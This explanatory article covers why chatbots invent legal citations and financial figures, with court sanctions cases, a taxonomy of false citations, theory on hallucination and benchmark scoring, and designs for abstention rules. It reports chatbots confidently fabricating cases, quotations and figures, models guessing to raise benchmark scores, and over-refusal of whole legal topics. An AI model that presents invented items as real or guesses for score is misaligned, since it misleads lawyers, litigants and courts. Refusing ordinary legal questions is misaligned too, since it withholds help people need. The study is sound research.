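# Training chatbots not to invent legal citations or financial figures

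## What invented citations and financial figures are

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write by producing likely text one small piece at a time. Some of that text can be looked up, such as the name and reference of a court case, a quotation, or a company's revenue for a given year. A fabrication is an item of this kind that the model presents as real but that no record supports. The term is more exact than the common word "hallucination", which people apply to nearly any false output, including bad summaries and bad reasoning. Developers can try to train a model to withhold fabrications or mark them as unverified. People in law and finance act on these details, so it matters a great deal whether the training works reliably and how many good answers are lost as a result.

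### Two court cases, three years apart

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit, and Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for supporting precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist, according to Charlotin's online database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

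Judge P. Kevin Castel asked an appeals court about *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented opinions, which that court had supposedly issued. According to Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023), the clerk replied that the court had had no case with a party of that name since 2010 and that the docket number on the "opinion" belonged to a different case. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. His ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* lists the harms of fake opinions, including the risk that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine.

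Lawyers were still filing invented citations in 2026, when the risk was well known. That January, the plaintiffs filed a brief in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware Court of Chancery dispute over the advancement of legal fees. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (November 2026), the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed without checking the authorities himself. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the invented sentences but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize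 the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics.

### How many filings

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined an earlier version of his data with their own searches and found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

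Charlotin includes a case in his database only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. The database misses false citations that nobody notices, so its total is a minimum. The total cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many accurate filings lawyers have drafted with a chatbot.

The direction of the trend is in dispute. Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. He credits better models and tools for most of the fall, and told Robert there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Liu and colleagues, writing earlier in the year, described a number that was growing year over year. Both can be right. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for all earlier years (assuming they come from the same count as the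 total), so 2026 is easily the worst year on record despite the decline. Rulings also trail filings by months, as *Leiske* did, so a low count in autumn partly reflects what lawyers filed in the spring.

Lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed AI-assisted legal documents containing errors were most often using general-purpose chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

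Courts had sanctioned dozens of lawyers by September 2026, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Fines of a few thousand dollars are common, but the client can lose far more. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) describes how a New York judge entered default judgment against a company in February 2026 because its lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings. In what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the attorneys who had caught the errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

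### Five ways a citation can be false

An American case citation gives the location of a decision. The invented *Varghese* decision was cited as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which means volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, starting at page 1339, from the Eleventh Circuit appeals court in 2019. Lawyers often add a pincite, the page with the passage they rely on. Any part of the citation can be wrong, and so can the account of what the case decided. Liu and colleagues studied real filings and sorted the errors into five kinds.

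A non-existent citation refers to a case that does not exist, such as *Varghese*. Another example is "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a self-represented plaintiff cited in a Nevada suit.

A second kind joins the name of one case to the reference of another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. An invented citation can also resemble more than one real case. The lawyer in the default-judgment case cited a "Himmelstein v. Comcast" that does not exist, with a reference that leads to the middle of a criminal appeal. Failla worked out in *Opinion and Order* that he had meant a New York decision in a suit brought by a law firm called Himmelstein. There is also a real Himmelstein suit against Comcast, but it has a different reference and concerns a different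 subject.

A wrong page reference names the right case but gives a page that does not support the point, such as page 511 when the passage is on page 514. Courts do not always treat this as trivial. One Ohio judge warned a lawyer that the court would disregard citations without exact page references.

A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the cited opinion does not contain. The best example also comes from Failla's case. Defending himself against sanctions, the lawyer quoted *Mata* to contrast his conduct with that of the lawyers in that case, but the quoted words do not appear in the opinion. Failla used a web search to trace them to an article about *Mata* on a law firm's site.

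The last kind is a real case cited for a point it does not support. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, an attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content of a statement and its origin. The decision exists but does not address identifying a speaker's defamatory words. The "corrected" brief in *Leiske* is another example.

The five kinds take different amounts of work to catch. Looking up the reference exposes the first two. Catching the next two requires the text of the opinion, and catching the last requires someone to read and understand it. One filing can contain several kinds. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Liu and colleagues counted only the first two kinds when they measured how often chatbots invent citations, so they call their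 result a lower bound.

### The same errors in financial figures

Like a legal citation, a financial figure is identified by specific details: the company, the line in its accounts, the period, the currency and the unit. For example, an imaginary manufacturer reports revenue of $3.9 billion for 2024 and $4.2 billion for 2025.

The simplest financial error is an invented figure, such as a 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion that appears in no filing. It is the equivalent of citing a legal case that doesn't exist.

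A model can also misreport a real figure. It might give $3.9 billion as the revenue for 2025 when that was another year's revenue, give a competitor's revenue, or read a table in thousands as though it were in millions. This error resembles the mismatched case name, and it is harder to catch than an invented number because someone who searches the accounts for "3.9" will find it.

The remaining error is a wrong calculation from right inputs. Revenue grew by 0.3 divided by 3.9, or 7.7%, but a model that divides by the later year's revenue gets 7.1%. Both inputs match the accounts, so only redoing the calculation exposes the mistake. No record supports the 7.1%, so it counts as a fabrication under the definition above, though an unusual one because the model had everything it needed. The model should use a calculator rather than decline to answer, since the question has a correct answer.

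There is much less public evidence about invented figures than about invented citations, because judges often write opinions about the false citations they find, while a firm can correct a false number in a draft without telling anyone. The closest thing to a count is a Haus Research audit of Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions in prose and cites web pages. The AI Downside's blog post *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus checked 1,826 citations behind factual claims about 210 technology companies and found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or that contained none of the cited figures. That percentage is a weak guide to how often the figures themselves were false, because it combines dead links with missing numbers, and a figure can be correct even when the wrong page is cited for it. In June, *A major KPMG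 report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026) covered hallucinated material in a publication by KPMG, one of the big accounting firms, but the problem was again with citations, not financial figures.

### Declining, refusing and flagging

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a precedent that would rescue a late claim against an airline. A model that declines to name a case can reply that it does not know of one and still explain the time limit, describe the arguments lawyers usually make and suggest where to search. A model that refuses the topic replies only that it cannot give legal advice. Refusal also prevents fabrication, but it removes an explanation that may well have been sound and that a person without a lawyer may need most. The aim is to train the model to decline to name a case without training it to refuse the topic.

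Flagging is the middle course, in which the model gives the case name and warns next to it that the citation is unverified. A general notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes does not count as flagging, because it doesn't help the reader tell which items are doubtful.

How a model should behave depends partly on the sources it has. A model answers closed-book when it relies only on what it learned in training, without search or documents. With retrieval, software first fetches documents or records, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval gives the model material to copy from and the reader a source to check, but the model can still fabricate. The tool in *Leiske* was a search product. Commercial legal research tools built on retrieval still hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. A model can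 also fabricate when the user supplies the document. In a New Mexico murder appeal that Reuters reported, the defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and asked for a summary. The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, and the state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt.

A model first learns from a huge amount of text by predicting what comes next. In the next stage, called post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward some of its answers over others, until it behaves like an assistant. Post-training is when they can most directly teach it when to answer and when to decline.

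Describing the result takes two numbers, because a model that declined every question would make no errors. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. The error rate among answers (many papers call it "risk") is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 8 wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its error rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. After further training it declines 20 more questions, 6 that it would have got wrong and 14 that it would have got right. Coverage drops to 60%, and the error rate to 2 out of 60, about 3.3%. The 14 lost correct answers are over-refusals, and a developer who reported only the error rate would hide them.

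The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per citation or per document. A legal brief contains many citations, and one false citation can lead to a sanction. If each citation has a 5% chance of being false, and errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than older ones, so a model can become more accurate per citation and still produce as many briefs with false citations as before.

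## Why language models invent specific facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation of fabrication. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper traces the problem to both stages of training. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards inventing facts that follow no pattern, even if all the text it learned from was true. Post-training could remove the habit, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. The paper proves the claim about prediction as a theorem, and supports the claim about tests with an argument about incentives and some measurements.

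### Writing true text and recognizing it

A model that has finished only the first stage of training is called a base model. It assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Kalai and colleagues leave gibberish aside and divide the plausible texts into valid ones and errors, with "I don't know" counting as valid. The generation error rate is the share of the model's output that consists of errors. (It is lower than the error rate among answers whenever the model sometimes declines, because declined questions stay in the total.)

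They then set up a judging test. Half of its items are true statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any base model can take this test, because its probabilities can serve as verdicts. If E is the number of possible errors, a text counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an "error" otherwise. The theorem connects the two rates:

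generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. If these counts vary between questions, V is the largest count of valid responses and E is the smallest count of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that does.

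The proof has two cases. In the first, the model gives a false statement a probability above the cut-off of 1/E. That statement makes up at most 1/(2E) of the judging test, so it counts at least twice as much in generation. In the second, the model gives some true statements probabilities below the cut-off. Together, these can make up at most V/E of its output. But the total probability of the model's output below the cut-off must match the training distribution to within δ, so the rest of that output must be errors.

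Both correction terms are small for the facts that matter here. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. The gap δ is small because training a base model tends to close it. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the texts above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

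If a person's birthday never appeared in training, and the training text always answers such questions with a date, the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the right one, and gets half of the judging test wrong. The theorem then gives a generation error rate of at least 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

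Language models make few spelling errors because spelling follows rules they can learn from examples, but no rule predicts a person's birthday. A model can also get a question wrong when a rule does exist, if it represents the problem badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. False statements in the training text cause further errors, which the theorem does not cover.

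### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) estimates how many facts are like the missing birthday, using a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how much of the world's text concerns facts missing from that training text. A calibrated model produces statements about such facts about as often as they occur in real text, and it has to make up the details.

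The 2025 paper derives this result from the judging theorem and extends it to cover questions and declining. With at least 99% probability,

generation error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The third term allows for chance in which facts turn up in training. It takes about 12 percentage points off the bound for a million examples but only half a point for a billion, so the result has force only for large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to S, so the bound can't be much improved.

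S is a share of mentions, so it can be low even when most cases appear only once. For example, a training text might contain 1,000 mentions of court decisions, with 800 going to ten leading cases and one each to 200 minor cases. S is then 20%, although 95% of the cases appear only once. A base model could be right about every leading case, wrong about nearly every minor one, and still have an overall error rate of about 20%. A lawyer who asked only about minor cases would see a far higher rate. The volume and page number in a citation are much like a birthday, because they can't be predicted from anything about the parties.

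Company accounts could follow the same pattern. A large listed company's revenue appears in filings, news reports and analysts' notes, while a small private company's may appear in a single filing. These examples are illustrations and do not come from a count of how often court cases or accounts appear in any training text.

The seen-once result may not explain most invented citations. Books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, on personal web pages, in indexes and in other people's references. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for a model to invent them, yet references are among the best-known fabrications. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in Nature, suggests that the fault lies in the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably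 than a database would. The same doubt applies to published court decisions, which are also copied widely, so the seen-once result fits an obscure trial-court order better than a much-cited appeal.

This explanation doesn't cover some of the errors in the previous section. When the user supplies the document, as the lawyer in the New Mexico murder appeal did with the trial transcript, the model can check its summary against the text, and Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for it to fabricate. A growth rate miscalculated from correct revenues isn't an error about an arbitrary fact either, because arithmetic follows rules.

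Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the seen-once relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of seen-once facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The false share rose only about half as fast as the seen-once share, which is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

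Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies, and again saw more false statements when more facts appeared only once. The theory also implies that a less calibrated model could fabricate less. To test this, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, which made the model overconfident about them. In the smallest T5 model, false statements fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements. Repetition at the start of training reduced them, but only by 8–10%. The experiments are better evidence for the theory's account of the cause than for repetition as a remedy.

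### Why fabrication is not inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's title is easy to misread. They write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and the 2025 paper explains why in more detail. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Neither does a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and declines the rest. Both escape the theorem because they are bad at predicting ordinary text, which makes δ large. (Other theorems describe a trade-off between avoiding false output and producing the full range of true output.)

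The theorem therefore applies to calibrated base models, but the chatbots that lawyers and analysts use have also been post-trained. In a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which both papers reprint, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training. This loss of calibration means the theorem no longer implies that the model must fabricate, though it doesn't prove that the model fabricates less.

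Adding "I don't know" replies to the first stage of training would not be enough. The theorem holds no matter how many such replies the training text contains. A base model learns how often people decline to answer a given kind of question, but when it does answer, it still has to fill in a date or a page number. To avoid errors, it would have to decline when it doesn't know the answer itself, but the text it imitates was written by people with different gaps in their knowledge.

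A model does not have to be large to say that it doesn't know an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. By this reasoning, partial knowledge makes it harder to tell when a model should say it doesn't know, and a model trained on a lot of legal text has partial knowledge of many cases.

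### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

Developers use post-training to reduce false statements, with some success, especially against common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to score models undermine this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

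If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, guessing a page reference with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns 0. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that declines those 40 scores 60 and makes no errors. The model that guesses scores 64 on average and gives 36 wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the guesser higher, although more than a third of its answers are false. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, each of those guesses would lose 0.8 points on average.

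Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

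Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give false answers. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on general subjects, not law or finance. In the Nature version of their paper, they report that o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but it gave more than three times as many false answers.

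They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. On net, it answered another 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, so about one in ten of the extra answers was right. How often a model declines therefore depends partly on its instructions, not only on what it knows.

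The same incentive discourages developers from adopting fixes. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and compared its answers, and the system declined to answer if they disagreed. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. All four models made fewer errors but lost between 3 and 13 percentage points of accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject the fix for all of them.

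None of this establishes how much of the fabrication in current chatbots comes from the way benchmarks are scored. The researchers did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. Their argument, that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark results, is plausible but indirect. The incentive to score well is real, but developers can act against it, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer far more often than o4-mini and scored lower on accuracy.

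### What happens inside a model when it answers or declines

The statistical account treats the model as a black box, but other researchers have looked inside it for what makes it more likely to answer. One candidate is a signal of familiarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found features that respond to whether the model recognizes a person or thing. Strengthening or weakening these features could make a chat model decline questions about familiar things or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The features were already present in the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed them.

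*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a related mechanism that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress this default. Such a mechanism could fail when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the relevant facts. For example, a model could easily recognize China Southern Airlines without knowing of any case against it. This may have happened with the invented *Varghese* decision, but that is a guess, since nobody has examined the model in that state.

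Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision on a larger scale. They tested ten open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They used three benchmarks that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that does not contain the answer. Just before producing its first word, a model assigns a score to every word it could start with. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the best score for an opening such as "I don't know" from the best score for any other opening. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

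When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average. The models therefore carried information about which questions had answers. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each building block of the network and tuned the dials to separate the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to open all the dials in one run and to close them all in another. The parts that mattered were those whose dials resisted the pressure. In the median model, only 5.2% of the parts mattered. The parts that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that promote declining, which often act too weakly to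 reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up.

Amplifying the parts that promote declining by up to three times cut wrong decisions to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised wrong decisions to decline from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the change mostly replaced fabrication with over-refusal. Amplifying these parts by a thousand times still did not eliminate wrong decisions to answer, whereas amplifying the parts that promote answering by ten times removed nearly all wrong decisions to decline.

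The parts have less distinct roles than their names suggest. When the researchers removed the parts that promote answering, the models answered more often, and the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Those parts evidently help to recognize answerable questions as well as to start an answer. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it is relevant to a request for a precedent that does not exist, but not to a wrong page number for a real case.

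Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined wrong answers to answerable questions by testing three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions covered obscure facts that probably appeared in training, and others covered events after training ended. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, declined 147 questions, all about recent events, and answered 156 of the older questions incorrectly. It seems to have learned to decline when a question involves a recent date, but not when it lacks the fact. If larger models have the same weakness, they would invent items such as an obscure legal case from 1974.

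Kazei also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict before the model wrote its first word whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the probes beat the best prediction from the question alone by 7.4 and 16.3 percentage points. When he pushed the internal activity in the direction of declining, every reply opened like a refusal. But in Qwen, only about a third of those replies ended as real refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the reply to start with the words of a refusal worked equally often. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact, so the direction appears to control how a reply starts rather than what the model knows.

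*Abstention geometry* describes a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between the internal signal for whether a question has an answer and the tendency to decline to answer.

The models differed sharply on a different task, predicting whether an answer will be right. On Kazei's own questions, using Qwen's internal activity improved predictions by about 3 percentage points or less over using the question alone. On two standard sets of trivia questions, the improvement from Llama 3.2 3B's internal activity was 21 to 25 points, which was 5.7 times Qwen's margin on one set and 2.2 times on the other. Most of Llama's margin remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set and tested it on another. Model size did not explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model did little better. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been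 answering confidently and wrongly, and the published reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This comparison covers only three model families, so the training stage may not be the cause.

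## What the rule would have to say

A usable rule has to specify what the model should do at each level of confidence. To train a model to decline, as Meta did with Llama 3, a developer has to mark some answers as good and others as bad, and "never fabricate" does not tell the developer how to mark them. A model that names a precedent from memory has no record to check it against. At best it can estimate how likely the name is to be right, perhaps 95% for a famous appeal and 40% for an obscure order. A ban on any answer that could be false would rule out both. The model can't follow a ban on only those answers that turn out to be false, because it has to decide whether to answer before anyone checks.

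### The error penalty and the confidence threshold

The simplest version starts from a scoring scheme. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The number λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when

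p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls it Chow's threshold, after the researcher who published the rule in 1970.

The penalty, λ, is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 4.5, a value that Che and colleagues use as an example, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. With λ = 9 it is 0.9. Setting λ to 0 reproduces the scoring of most benchmarks. A literal "never" would need a threshold of 1, which no finite penalty produces.

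Suppose lawyers ask a model for 100 precedents. It has a 97% chance of being right on 40 of them, 85% on another 30 and 60% on the last 30, and it estimates these chances accurately.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers expected | Error rate among answers | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 17.7 | 17.7% | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 70 | 5.7 | 8.1% | 18 |
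| 9 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.2 | 3.0% | 43.5 |

The threshold limits the risk on each answer, so the overall error rate is usually lower than the limit. With λ = 9, the model answers when the risk of error is at most 10%, but only 3% of its answers are wrong. This setting also leads to 43.5 over-refusals for every 100 questions.

This assumes that the model's estimates are accurate. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it estimates its chance of being right at 90% or more, then with λ = 9 each of those answers loses two points on average. Choosing a penalty also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the matching threshold. Che and colleagues show that once a model answers only rarely, one common training method behaves as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose.

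### Why a court filing needs a higher penalty

The penalty λ is the ratio of the harm of a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one, with declining counted as zero. In a court filing, a false citation can lead to a fine or even make the client lose the case. If the model declines, the lawyer has to search a legal database, which a careful lawyer would do anyway. Even λ = 9 looks low here. If errors are independent, each citation in a brief with 20 citations needs a 99.7% chance of being right for the brief to have a 95% chance of containing no false ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 390.

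By contrast, someone trying to remember a case from a documentary loses a minute of searching if the name is wrong, and a near miss may lead them to the right one. A penalty of 1 or less seems reasonable here.

The subject of a question doesn't determine how much harm a wrong answer could do. A lawyer who checks every citation and a self-represented litigant who pastes the answer into a filing could type identical words. For the lawyer, a doubtful lead is useful and a false one wastes a few minutes. The chatbot often can't tell which of them is asking. A developer could set one penalty for everyone, have the model infer the stakes from the conversation, or let the user state them. Kalai and colleagues favour stating the stakes. Che and colleagues summarize the proposal as penalizing errors, giving partial or no credit for declining, and telling the model the stakes, in both tests and training.

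Partial credit makes sense because a reply that declines to name a case can still help with the rest of the question. If such a reply earns d points, the threshold becomes (λ + d)/(1 + λ). With d = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when λ = 1, but only from 0.9 to 0.92 when λ = 9, so the credit has the most effect when the stakes are low.

The rule also has to define what counts as one answer. Suppose a model is 98% sure that a case exists, 90% sure of the volume and first page if it does, and 60% sure of the pincite if the rest is right. The chance that the whole citation is right is about 53%, too low for λ = 4.5. Without the pincite it is 88%, which is high enough. If the rule treats the citation as a single item, the model would withhold a case it probably has right. Treating the parts separately would let it give the case and leave out the pincite.

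OpenAI (2025) took the second approach in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. It instructed the models to leave out uncertain details that the answer did not need. Whether a brief needs the page number depends on the court, and the Ohio judge threatened to disregard citations without one.

### A ban, a maximum rate, or a duty to verify or flag

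Lawmakers, courts or companies could write the rule in at least three forms, and each would lead a developer to build something different.

Under a ban on false items, one invented case puts the developer in breach. No confidence threshold below 1 is safe, so the developer can either train the model to decline every request for a specific item or use software to check that each item appears in a record before releasing it. Such checks work well for case names, references and quotations, but less well for the claim that a case supports a point.

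*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to identify, but often fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It says such rules make most sense when, among other things, errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. Invented citations in court filings are arguably that serious.

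Askell and Carlsmith also warn that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. By the same reasoning, a model that learns to refuse every request for a citation might start refusing legal questions in general.

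A maximum rate, such as one false citation per hundred, allows some errors. The developer has to know which questions count, because the error rate depends on the mix of questions. A model that makes no errors on 900 requests for famous decisions and 10 errors on 100 requests for obscure ones has an error rate of 1%. It meets the limit, but a lawyer who needs obscure decisions gets a false citation one time in ten. The rule also has to set a minimum share of requests that the model must answer, so that a model can't comply by declining them all.

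A maximum error rate can even reward guessing. If the limit is 10% in the example of 100 precedents, a model that answers the 70 safer requests has an error rate of 8.1%. It can then add four guesses that are each 60% likely to be right and stay within the limit, because the safer answers keep the overall rate down. An error penalty of 4.5 would rule out those four guesses because it applies to each answer separately.

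Under a duty to verify or flag, the model may give a citation or figure if it has matched it to a record or attaches a specific warning. The developer has to connect the model to records and decide when a warning is enough. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec offers a starting point because it ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

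To train on that ranking, a developer has to give each outcome a number. Suppose a plain right answer earns 1 point, a flagged right answer 0.6, declining 0, a flagged wrong answer −2 and a plain wrong answer −9. On average, flagging then scores higher than declining when the answer has more than a 77% chance of being right, and a plain answer scores higher than a flagged one only above about 95%. Between those levels, the model should give the item with a warning.

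The ranking alone does not determine these levels. If a flagged wrong answer lost only half a point, the order of outcomes would be the same, but flagging would beat declining from about 45%, and the model would give some citations that were more likely false than true.

A developer could also comply by flagging everything, which would leave the reader no better informed. To prevent this, the rule could require that flagged items turn out wrong much more often than unflagged ones. For court filings, verification seems the most practical of these options because it depends least on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. For casual questions, where an unconfirmed lead has some value, flagging is often enough.

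Any of these forms has to define where declining ends and flagging begins. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on declining, treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty as well as refusing outright. In one of its examples, the model says that it can't answer and then suggests what the answer might be. If a grader counts this as declining, a model could keep supplying invented cases without being marked wrong. For citations and figures, it is safer to count any reply that contains the specific item as an answer, and then judge only whether the model gave an adequate warning.

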